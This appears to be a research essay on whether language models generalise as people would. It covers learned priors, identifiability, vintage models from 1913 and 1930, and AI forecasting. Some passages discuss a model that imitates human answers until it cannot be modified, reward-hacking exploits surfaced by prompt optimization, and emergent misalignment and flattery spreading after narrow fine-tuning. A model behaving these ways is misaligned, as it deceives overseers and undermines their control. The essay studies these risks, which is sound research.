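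If a text contains 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 0.00004. A single contradiction reduces it to zero. A tiny probability isn't necessarily a problem, because the search only compares one text with another, and Christiano thought people might find it easier to judge the ratio of two texts' probabilities than an absolute probability. Comparing texts is still difficult because their statements are not independent. Changing one can affect the plausibility of many others, and a person can think about only a few at a time.

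Irving gave a reason to doubt that each statement depends on only a handful of others, which would let people judge the text in small groups. A language network can often move gradually between two sentences through many slightly different ones. It could start with a sentence about huskies looking like wolves and end with one about ripe tomatoes being red. Neighbouring sentences would mean nearly the same thing even though the first and last were unrelated, so there would be no boundary at which to divide them into groups. When Bowman and colleagues tried this with an earlier network, most of the intermediate sentences were grammatical, but "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it", and a Z that asserted both would have probability zero.

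Judgements about small groups of statements do not determine the probability of the whole text, as rolling a fair four-sided die shows. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" each have probability 1/2. Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4, when the roll is 1. If "the roll is 2 or 3" replaces the last statement, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. Someone who judged only single statements and pairs therefore could not tell a text that might be true from one that must be false.

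In a debate about Prior(Z), a dishonest debater could exploit this by truthfully citing every pair and inviting the judge to draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* therefore asks how to describe the cases where judgements about small groups mislead, so that a debate could forbid arguments that exploit them or an honest debater could always expose them briefly. The paper expresses uncertainty about whether to continue with such details or to work directly on interpreting ordinary networks. That uncertainty seems reasonable, because the shortcut fails with only three statements about the die, and a useful Z might contain billions.

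Even a correct Z would not guarantee a safe model. Training rewards the final network for generalising as people would, but a network with some other goal could still imitate their answers until it recognised that nobody could modify it any more. The scheme therefore helps more with the model that answers as the experts would than with the one that predicts well as a means to another goal. Barnes said on a podcast in 2021 that the researchers had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although it felt like the right direction.

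### Related work from 2025 and 2026

A brief search found no test of the full scheme from 2025 or 2026. The closest successor it found, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, stores what a system learns in readable instructions. It uses a method called GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to a model to earn more reward. The model's parameters stay fixed, so whatever the procedure learns should appear in the instructions. Researchers applied GEPA to tasks whose scoring rules a model could exploit, and the resulting instructions described the exploits in plain language. When the researchers deleted those descriptions, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate improvements.

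The instructions play something like the role of Z, and the result suggests that a search over text can find strategies that people can read and reject. But the search rewards only performance, with no term for how plausible people find the text, so people can reject a strategy only after the search has found it. The model that follows the instructions also interprets them with its own prior. One commenter proposed taking a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, turning as much as possible of what it had learned into instructions, and measuring the rest. That would quantify the unreadable knowledge that worried Barnes, at least for one kind of task.

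Other researchers have written a prior down explicitly without taking it from people's judgements. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) has a language model describe the background to a situation, for instance that rowing speeds vary widely among athletes and that stronger athletes tend to row faster. The system turns this description into a program that assigns probabilities to the variables and reasons from them. The assumptions can be inspected, but they come from the language model, so any fault in its prior can carry over into the program.

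*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes further and trains a network only on artificial sequences drawn from a prior that the researchers designed. The network then has to infer the patterns of a real language from its prompt. This is a much more direct way to choose a network's prior than searching for Z, but this prior describes general statistical patterns and contains nothing about what people believe.

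## Whether low training loss determines behaviour on new prompts

A low training loss limits a model's errors only on average. Whether it determines what the model does with a post dated 2027 therefore depends on how much each prompt contributes to that average.

### How the loss divides among prompts

Split every document into an opening x, which could serve as a prompt, and a continuation y. A model q gives the document the probability q(x) × q(y | x), so the negative logarithm is the sum of a term for the opening and a term for the continuation. Averaged over the training distribution p, the loss is

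L(q) = −Σ_x p(x) log q(x) + Σ_x p(x) × [−Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x)]

The term in square brackets is the model's loss on continuations of the prompt x, and p(x) is the probability of that prompt. If two models differ only in how they continue one prompt, the gap between their total losses is the gap on that prompt multiplied by its probability.

Suppose two models are identical except on one prompt, which opens one document in a billion. The first model continues it perfectly. The second continues it with a soup recipe, and gives the real continuation a probability 2^1,000 times smaller than the first does. This adds 1,000 bits to the second model's loss on a document that opens with the prompt, but only a millionth of a bit per document on average. A test set of a million documents has about a one in a thousand chance of containing the prompt, so the two models would almost certainly get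 exactly the same score. The table gives the same calculation for other frequencies.

| How often the prompt opens a document | Extra loss per document (bits) | Expected appearances in 100 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand | 1 | 100,000 |
| Once in a million | 0.001 | 100 |
| Once in a billion | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, a corpus of 100 million documents has about a 90% chance of not containing the prompt, in which case nothing in the corpus favours the better model. A larger corpus would help in that row but not in the last one.

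This is less of a problem for ordinary use than it sounds. Nearly every paragraph anyone writes has a probability far below one in a billion, but together such paragraphs make up most of the corpus, so a model that failed on all of them would have a very high loss. The effect of a mistake on the loss depends on the total probability of all the prompts on which the model makes it. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a model that failed to continue Christiano's next post coherently would probably fail on other new blog posts too, which would raise its loss on many documents. A mistake has little effect on the loss when it is confined to a kind of prompt that is rare as a whole. Genuine pages written after the corpus was collected are one such kind, since the corpus contains none.

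### Equal loss and different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that statistical generalisation is not enough to understand language models. They use the term to mean that performance on the training data carries over to unseen data from the same distribution. They propose studying models in what they call the saturation regime, where the loss on unseen text is as low as it can go. Many different models reach that minimum, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them.

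They describe this in terms of identifiability. A property of a model is identifiable if unlimited data from the training distribution would determine it. A prompt with probability zero under that distribution never appears in the data, so the model's continuations of it are non-identifiable.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, on an artificial language with two rules: each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first, as in "aabb". The training data contained only correct strings, so a prompt such as "bbaab", which breaks the rule about order, never occurred in it. A model could still make the numbers equal by adding one more a. Given eight-letter prompts that broke the order rule, the trained model completed 43.7% of them with equal numbers, averaged over 20 training runs. An untrained network never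 did so. They then trained two more models with an additional signal, one with helpful examples and one with poisoned examples. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule about equal numbers at widely different rates. The loss alone therefore cannot explain the 43.7%, which the researchers attribute to inductive bias.

Real text seldom has such clean boundaries, and perhaps every string has some tiny probability. If so, unlimited data would determine the model completely, but a model could still come extremely close to the best possible loss and lack an important property. Reizinger and colleagues call this ε-non-identifiability, where ε is the permitted KL divergence. They prove it for in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from solved examples in a prompt. They start from an artificial training distribution for which a perfect model provably has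 this ability. After certain long prompts, they swap the probabilities of the two likeliest answers, so that the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability. If those probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the swap would add about 0.12 bits of KL divergence on each such prompt. Longer prompts are rarer, so using long enough prompts makes the total increase as small as one likes.

This proves only that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Large language models do learn from examples in their prompts, so in practice training seems to avoid the perverse solutions, at least for this ability, but the proof shows that low loss can't be the reason.

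Two networks with different parameters can also compute exactly the same function. No test of their outputs could distinguish them, but they may respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and co-authors in which models with the same pre-training loss differed by 10% in accuracy on a later task after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). So even a base model's behaviour on every possible prompt would not determine how it generalises from new examples.

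### Completing a broken pattern

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with six artificial languages and five kinds of network: the transformer, a simple linear model, an older recurrent network (LSTM), its recent successor (xLSTM), and a newer design without the transformer's attention mechanism (Mamba). Each language combines two rules, and each test prompt breaks one of them but leaves the other possible to satisfy. The table shows the percentage of completions that satisfied the remaining rule, averaged over five training runs. "Chance" is a model that picks every symbol at random.

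| Language | Remaining rule | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15 | 28 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets match | 13 | 0 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
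| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Paired brackets that may cross | Square brackets match | 13 | 0 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

No design did best on every language. The transformer did well with brackets but poorly when it had to tell odd numbers from even ones, a task known to be hard for transformers. It also failed on ordinary prompts in the two languages that required this, so its low scores there are little evidence about its ability to extrapolate.

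The third row is a better test. All four networks other than the linear one followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts, with nearly the same test loss (0.019 to 0.022). Yet their success on the broken prompts ranged from 30% to 66%, and the transformer did best despite having the highest loss of the four. These percentages somewhat overstate typical accuracy, because Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest accuracy each network reached during training. The transformer's results also varied considerably between runs.

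Matching the numbers of a's and b's is less obviously the right way to complete "bbaab" than the table suggests. Every string in the training data also obeys the rule that the last run of b's is as long as the run of a's before it. Following that rule means adding another b, which gives "bbaabb", with four b's and only two a's. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could have other equivalent definitions, but the definitions are equivalent only for correct strings, and the test uses incorrect ones. In a pilot study, people who had seen three examples of this language were better at keeping a's before b's in the part they added than at making the total numbers match. The pilot was too small for firm conclusions, but the participants clearly did not all regard equal numbers as the obvious rule to keep.

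The paper goes on to ask what an ideal model should do. Its answer adapts the Solomonoff prior:

P(y | x, D) = Σ_i w_i(D) × p_i(y | x), with w_i(D) proportional to 2^(−K_i) × p_i(D)

Here D is the training data, each p_i is a possible explanation of how text continues, and K_i is the length of the shortest program for it. An explanation must include a rule for continuing every prompt, even prompts to which it assigns zero probability. Each explanation's weight depends on D and K_i, but not on the prompt. Mészáros and colleagues justify this by imagining that someone tampers with the opening of a text and the original process then continues it. Because the opening came from the tamperer, it gives no evidence about which explanation is true.

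Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, treat a prompt as an observation that the model should learn from. The difference matters for a post dated 2027. If the date is an observation, the model should infer which worlds would contain such a page. If a researcher has changed the date, the model should continue the text as the ordinary process would if given that heading.

The proposed ideal depends on the choice of programming language even more than Solomonoff's method does. On a single sequence, Solomonoff's predictions eventually approach the true probabilities whatever the starting weights, but for impossible prompts the starting weights matter even with unlimited data. Mészáros and colleagues offer evidence that real networks behave somewhat like the ideal. Their transformer first learned to put a's before b's, which they consider the simpler rule, and then learned to match the numbers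 of each. They describe their argument that this explains rule extrapolation as informal.

### Reversals within one training run

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a single network can repeatedly change how it extrapolates while its loss hardly changes. This is more surprising than networks of different designs extrapolating differently. They tested checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, from OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers have released the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

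In one test, the prompt contains three solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. It lost the ability and regained it within about 40 billion tokens, or 2% of its training up to that point.

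The other tests are similarly tricky. In one, the prompt might label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", to see whether a model adopts the new labels or keeps their usual meanings. Another gives obviously true and false statements as examples, then asks about truths that sound false, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A third gives 90 to 102 unremarkable facts about a historical figure without naming him. OLMo3-32B could identify Hitler from such facts about 90% of the time once it had trained on two trillion tokens. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

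Wen and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so the models were not getting better and worse at everything. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, which rules out small changes tipping a model from one answer to the other. A single further training step made almost no difference, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The models had not had too little training either, since they had received between 9 and 90 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for their size.

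Wen and colleagues suggest that the swings occur because general and shallow methods compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which wins. Their controls don't establish this, but it fits a small experiment in which they chose the training data to favour one method or the other and the swings settled in the intended direction. Describing a model as switching between "parrot" and "intelligence" also suggests a more general change than the results support. A checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another. Even for two collections of film reviews, the correlation in performance was only 0.43 in an earlier version of the study, posted in May 2026.

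Still, the differences between checkpoints had practical effects. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint that did well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, with one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same additional training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier one was also much harder to manipulate by writing the first words of its answer (53% against 21% on their measure of robustness). It even did better than the final model. So a developer who stopped training a little sooner could have ended up with a model that had a similar loss but behaved noticeably differently after post-training.

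The training loss does not determine which answer counts as correct or intelligent in either test. In the test with the sums, both rules fit every solved example in the prompt, and most people would call 8 correct because they give the questions more weight than the order of the answers. In the test with swapped labels, the study counts an answer as intelligent if it follows the examples, even though this contradicts what the model learned from the corpus about the word "negative".

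### Bird names and the nineteenth century

Fine-tuning gives a clearer case of a model generalising in a way its trainers may not have intended. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Jan Betley and co-authors that training on outdated bird names led models to behave as though they were in the nineteenth century. The change extended to subjects other than birds.

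The training examples fit two candidates for the correct generalisation. One is that the model should use old names for birds and otherwise stay as it was, and the other is that it should write like someone from the period when those names were current.

If the examples are evidence about who is writing, there is a good case for the broad reading, that the writer is from the nineteenth century. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model assigns a nineteenth-century writer a hundred times the probability of a modern writer who uses old names only for birds. Both writers would use the old bird names, so the examples leave the odds at a hundred to one. But if the examples are a request from a developer who wants a tool for old ornithology books, the narrow reading is better, because a user who asked that tool about medicine would not want advice from 1850. The format of the examples is also evidence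 about the writer. No genuine nineteenth-century text is a conversation with an AI assistant, so a careful reader should suspect that someone was playing a part.

The developer could settle the matter with a few examples that pair an old bird name with a modern fact. Without them, I think there is no answer until someone says what the fine-tuning examples are supposed to represent.

A related experiment suggests that such generalisations may exist in a model before fine-tuning. Chua and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short exchanges in which it claims to be conscious, and measured how often it then showed various related traits. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) compares this with putting ten of the exchanges in the original model's prompt. On average, the traits appeared 31.5% of the time after fine-tuning and 27.4% of the time with the ten examples. An instruction to pretend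 to be conscious produced them 82.3% of the time. Fine-tuning thus seems to have worked much like showing the model the evidence and letting it infer what sort of speaker it was, and differently from telling it to pretend. This comparison covers only one model and one set of traits, and in other cases the examples in the prompt often had a weaker effect.

We can also judge these results by Christiano's standard for extrapolation, which is what people would conclude if they had absorbed all the data. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 fine-tuning datasets and predict which of eight behaviours each would induce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets induced several of the behaviours. A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%. When only the behaviour a dataset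 was meant to induce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, while random guessing would have scored 12.5%.

These datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so people would surely do better with typical ones. Predicting what a network will do also differs from deciding what it ought to do. But the result suggests that people and networks can generalise very differently from the same examples, as Christiano feared.

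The models' generalisations matched one another more often than they matched people's judgements. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using one small model, then used them to fine-tune five other models from two families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets. The figure was 85% for datasets that induced a nineteenth-century persona and 53% for those that all the automated judges had got wrong. The models therefore share a tendency, but chance also has a fair amount of influence, because some effects did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again.

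Developers' choices affect this tendency too. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how often a fine-tuned model showed a persona on the subject it was trained on often predicted how often it did so on other subjects, with a nearly linear relationship once the rates were suitably rescaled. Fine-tuning only the earlier layers of a network made an unsafe persona spread further than fine-tuning only the later ones, whereas flattery spread about equally in both cases. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues look for a geometric explanation of why training on a few examples changes unrelated behaviour, since one might expect a network with so many parameters to absorb a small correction without other changes.

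### Whether networks prefer simple solutions

An optimist can reply that training doesn't select at random among the models that fit the data. If training tends to produce simple solutions and the world is fairly simple, the solution it produces may usually be the right one. It would then not produce the model with the soup recipe, because an exception for one prompt makes a model more complicated.

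Some recent theory supports this. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects the size of a network's parameters to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Developers often penalise large parameters during training, so this connection would give them a reason to expect something like Solomonoff's preference for short programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites findings that networks found by random search generalise well if they fit the training data, which suggests that the space of possible networks itself favours simple functions. The paper leaves open whether this bias extends to all short programs, and what practical training methods add to it.

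The theory depends on a definition of "simple", and different training conditions imply different definitions. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this in a type of small network that is easy to analyse. Training finds either the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights or the one with the smallest sum of their absolute values, depending on the scale of the network's initial parameters.

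Suppose a model multiplies two features by two weights and adds the results. Its only training example has features 1 and 2 and the correct output 2. The weights 0.4 and 0.8 fit this example with zero training loss, and so do 0 and 1. For a new case with features 1 and 0, the first pair gives 0.4 and the second gives 0. Which pair is simplest depends on the measure. Of all the weights that fit the example, the first pair has the smallest sum of squares (0.8, against 1 for the second), and the second has the smallest sum of absolute values (1, against 1.2 for the first).

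*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a more general version of this criticism. Any computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so it prefers what is simple by some standard. Showing that a network has a simplicity bias therefore doesn't show that its bias is a privileged one. The paper discusses Mingard and co-authors' argument that a bias towards simple functions would help explain the success of neural networks if it matched the structure of real data. It accepts that such analysis can be useful but sees little meaning in treating the network's bias as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. I think the criticism leaves Mingard and co-authors' claim intact, because that claim depends only on the match with real data, though nobody in 2022 could check that match for a post from 2027.

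According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical learning theory measures the simplicity of a whole class of models and proves that learning from a simple class generalises. Recent accounts of neural networks instead measure the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and they have no corresponding proof. Such a proof would presumably cover only new data from the same distribution as the training data.

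The direct evidence is mixed. In the May version of their study, Wen and colleagues tested whether several measures of a network's complexity predicted how well its checkpoints generalised. When they chose the best layer for each measure, the average correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54, but a random measure reached 0.4 when its layer was chosen the same way. Some checkpoints that generalised well were simple and others were complex, and the measures predicted generalisation on some datasets but not on others. These results are stronger evidence against those measures than against simplicity in general, because none of the measures closely approximates the length of a program. The September version no longer includes this test among its main applications.

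### Whether larger models converge

Another hope is that larger models will converge on the same way of extrapolating. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes simplicity bias as a property found throughout modern networks, and connects it to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and co-authors, which holds that large models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Similar representations would remove one source of disagreement between models, though the models could still answer an unfamiliar prompt differently.

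Larger models did better on many of Wen and colleagues' tests. Smaller models often stayed with the shallow method throughout training. Larger ones were more consistent between datasets, though they had the same sudden reversals on harder tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found a similar effect of ability in models fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Stronger models learned procedures that also helped in other subjects, and could do so even from a simple arithmetic game. Weaker models given the same solutions mainly learned to write at length. Performance in other subjects could fall before recovering, so a researcher who stopped training early might wrongly conclude that a model had failed to generalise.

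However, the same training weakened the models' safety behaviour. A larger model may generalise more broadly and reliably, yet still not in the way anyone wants. Emergent misalignment is an especially clear example, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models with more than 200 billion parameters consistently developed it, while models with fewer than 70 billion did not. With medical examples instead of code, the correlation between model size and the decline in alignment scores was 0.90, though the study covered only a dozen models. The effect also varied between checkpoints of OLMo3, as the same insecure code made some more misaligned and others slightly safer.

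There is reasonable evidence that larger models agree more with each other, but much less that they converge on the extrapolation people would choose. A preference for simplicity could even lead them all to the wrong rule about dates, such as that any date after 2022 is made up. The sensible rule compares a page's date with the day the page was collected. The text usually doesn't state that day, so a network would have to infer it and allow for a different one in future, whereas the wrong rule needs only a fixed year. For a network trained only on text up to 2022, the wrong rule may therefore have the shorter description. Researchers can test this with vintage models and later text.

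## Whether models predict the future or imitate text that claims to come from it

A network trained only on text up to 2022 could treat every later date as made up without predicting its training text any worse. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt for the contents of the Alignment Forum in 2050. A model might infer a plausible course of events up to 2050 and write what researchers would have published by then. Or it might construct a counterfactual version of today in which a page with that date exists. A model that treats later dates as made up would probably write a page that only pretends to be from 2050, as the commenter under Treutlein's post expected.

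### When the camera stops

Whether a model predicts the future or imitates text that claims to come from it depends on what the model has learned about how the world becomes training text. If it has learned that this process stopped at a fixed date, it has to explain every prompt by something that happened before then. If it has learned that the process might still be going on, one possible explanation for a prompt is that it is a real page from the future.

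Suppose an undated prompt presents a full solution to the alignment problem. Say there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone produced a real solution by the end of 2022, and a one-in-ten chance that someone will do so between 2023 and 2050. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out false claims and jokes.) If the model assigns a 1% probability to its data collection continuing until 2050, a solution from the future is a thousand times as likely as one from the present. If it assigns a probability of one in a billion, a solution from the present is ten thousand times as likely. So a model can have excellent beliefs about the world and still never describe the future, because of what it assumes about when data collection ends.

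The training corpus gives mixed evidence about whether the text a model predicts could come from the future. The corpus contains nothing written after it was collected, so Hubinger and colleagues think a model might assign a higher probability to somebody having already solved alignment than to a later solution having entered its data. But the corpus already includes text from many different dates, which makes later dates fairly natural to expect. The group's best guess in 2023 was that models mostly simulated alternative versions of the present. They also thought developers could probably train models to predict the future instead, for instance by using time-ordered text or date labels.

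Hubinger and colleagues were not sure that developers should want a model to predict the real future. That future may contain powerful AI systems with bad aims, and the model might reproduce their writing. Predicting a counterfactual present avoids some of that danger, but it restricts the model to work that somebody today could plausibly have produced, even if the model is capable of better. It can also be dangerous. If a solution to alignment is almost impossible today, a model that has to explain one might infer that something very strange has happened, such as a malign superintelligence deceiving everybody. It might instead infer that alignment research is further along in this imagined present, which Hubinger and colleagues note would limit how strange its other explanations could become.

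A definitive alignment textbook with endorsements could also be an April Fools' post, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that a joke would rarely produce. For example, the page could stay up for several days, appear at another time of year, and carry statements cryptographically signed by researchers. These details make a joke a less likely explanation, which helps if the model predicts real textbooks from the future. But if the model only predicts pages that could exist now, each detail also makes the page harder to explain.

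### The tests of 2023

Their evidence for this guess was informal. GPT-3.5 tended to write as someone in the present would, even when they told it not to. For example, it used "today" to mean the actual present instead of the future date in the prompt. They also showed text-davinci-002, an early model in that series, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether the excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated its date.

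A model predicting data whose collection stopped in 2022 would reject articles with later dates, but GPT-3.5's judgements were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Since it overlooked the month in the snow report, it may not be reasoning about data collection when it judges the year. Hubinger and colleagues said only that they weakly believed GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

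They also withdrew an example that added a future date to a title about solving alignment, because further tests convinced them that the effect of the date was not clearly real. Their paper now adds the words "ARC Technical Report" to the title instead. The models in these tests are now several generations old, and judging whether an article is authentic is a different task from continuing one. A model could call a page from 2050 fake when asked and still continue it as though it were genuine.

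### Models that stop in 1930 and 1913

Vintage models allow a better test because we already know what happened after their training text ends. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured the surprise of each as the model's loss in bits divided by the description's length in bytes (a byte is roughly one letter). Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

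Some later facts had leaked into the corpus despite a filter for anachronisms. Modern documents can carry old dates by mistake, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks would make events of the 1930s and 1940s less surprising to the model than they should have been, which may partly explain why the rise is clearest afterwards.

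Post-training introduced another kind of modern influence. Levine and colleagues trained the conversational version on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar old books, but they also used current Claude models to rate its answers and converse with it. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles. The base model is therefore a better test of how a model extrapolates from 1930 text.

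Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They also tested talkie, several smaller vintage models and a modern one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries and measured how much probability each model assigned to a description of each event and the year it took place.

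| Model | Last year of training text | Surprise at events before the cutoff (bits per byte) | Surprise at events after the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
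| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

For the vintage models, surprise starts to rise around each cutoff and stays higher afterwards. Llama's surprise stays roughly flat over the same centuries, which is good evidence that the rise comes from the vintage models' training data and not from how Wikipedia describes recent events. Llama's figure for the period after its own cutoff is based on only 38 events. A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a model anticipates the future well. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio because its surprise is high for nearly all events, including those from its own period.

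The rise begins slightly before the cutoffs. That makes sense if people keep writing about an event for decades, because a corpus that ends in 1913 contains far fewer accounts of 1912 than of 1850.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give their dates. Their strict criterion required the right year and some correct detail beyond the question. By that criterion, the best version of TypewriterLM correctly answered 6.2% of questions about events before 1914, and Talkie's conversational version correctly answered 34.5% of those about events before its own cutoff. For later events, no model exceeded 0.1% on the strict criterion, or 0.9% when the judge accepted any correct detail. The low rates for later events are limited evidence against leakage, because a model that can recall so few of the events in its corpus would probably miss most of the leaked ones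 too.

The researchers traced two leaks to periodicals. A library may file every volume of a periodical under the year the first one appeared, so a journal of the House of Representatives that started in 1789 brought the Civil Rights Act of 1964 into a corpus that was supposed to end in 1913. An annual series on mineral resources similarly brought in the founding of Czechoslovakia. TypewriterLM also correctly dated the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919, and the researchers have not found the source. They count every correct answer about a later event as leakage. This is a sensible way to check a corpus, but it would also count a successful prediction as leakage.

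### What surprise at later events can show

A perfect extrapolator would also give many later events a low probability. Nobody in 1913 could have named the people who would govern Europe in 1940, so a model that gave those names a high probability would have been guessing or had seen later text. A low probability shows that a model didn't already know about an event, but it isn't enough to show that the model extrapolated badly.

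For a description of 100 bytes, TypewriterLM's average rises from about 124 bits before its cutoff to about 160 after it, a difference of 37 bits. Nobody knows how much the average would have risen with the best possible use of the same corpus. If that rise were 30 bits, for example, only 7 bits would be due to the model's shortcomings, and the rest would measure how unpredictable the twentieth century was.

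To estimate how well a model predicts the future, researchers would need to compare it with what well-informed people of the time expected. Those people left few probabilities for whole paragraphs of text, but they left forecasts of particular outcomes, including betting odds on elections, insurance premiums and government bond prices. If informed people in 1913 thought a war between the major powers had a one-in-ten chance of starting within two years, a model that gave it the same probability would have done as well as they did, even though it would have lost 3.3 bits when the war began. A model that gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance would have lost 10 bits. Matching the informed people would still not show that a model's forecast was the best possible, because they may have overlooked something too.

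The choice of events also affects the result. Timelines record events that later editors thought important and leave out crises that came to nothing. A model that predicted a catastrophe every year would show less surprise on such a list than a better-calibrated model, because its predictions of catastrophes that did not occur would not count against it. New names and technical terms also add to the surprise. Even a reader in 1930 who expected space travel would not have known that the first satellite would be called "Sputnik".

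In the test by Luo and colleagues, a model's loss on the year alone could provide more direct evidence about whether it treats later dates as real. If a model trained on text up to 1913 treats the described event as being in the future and gives each of the next hundred years equal probability, its loss on the correct year should be about 7 bits. If it has learned that the text it predicts is never from after 1913, it should give later years very little probability, and the loss on the year might be 20 bits or more. The published averages combine the year with the description, so they don't distinguish these cases, but scoring the year separately would be a simple addition to the experiment.

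### How well current models forecast

Current models are good at answering questions about the near future. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is the institute's test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, some drawn from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

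The comparison is limited because the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024. The institute has to extrapolate from their performance then, which it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to measuring improving AI systems against this fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

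Another problem with the market questions is that entrants receive the current market price with each question and can simply repeat it. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entrants, Dominus (2026) found, after allowing for the number of comparisons, that none had beaten that price. This applied to both the superforecasters' median and Cassi AI's system. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little more than using the price sensibly.

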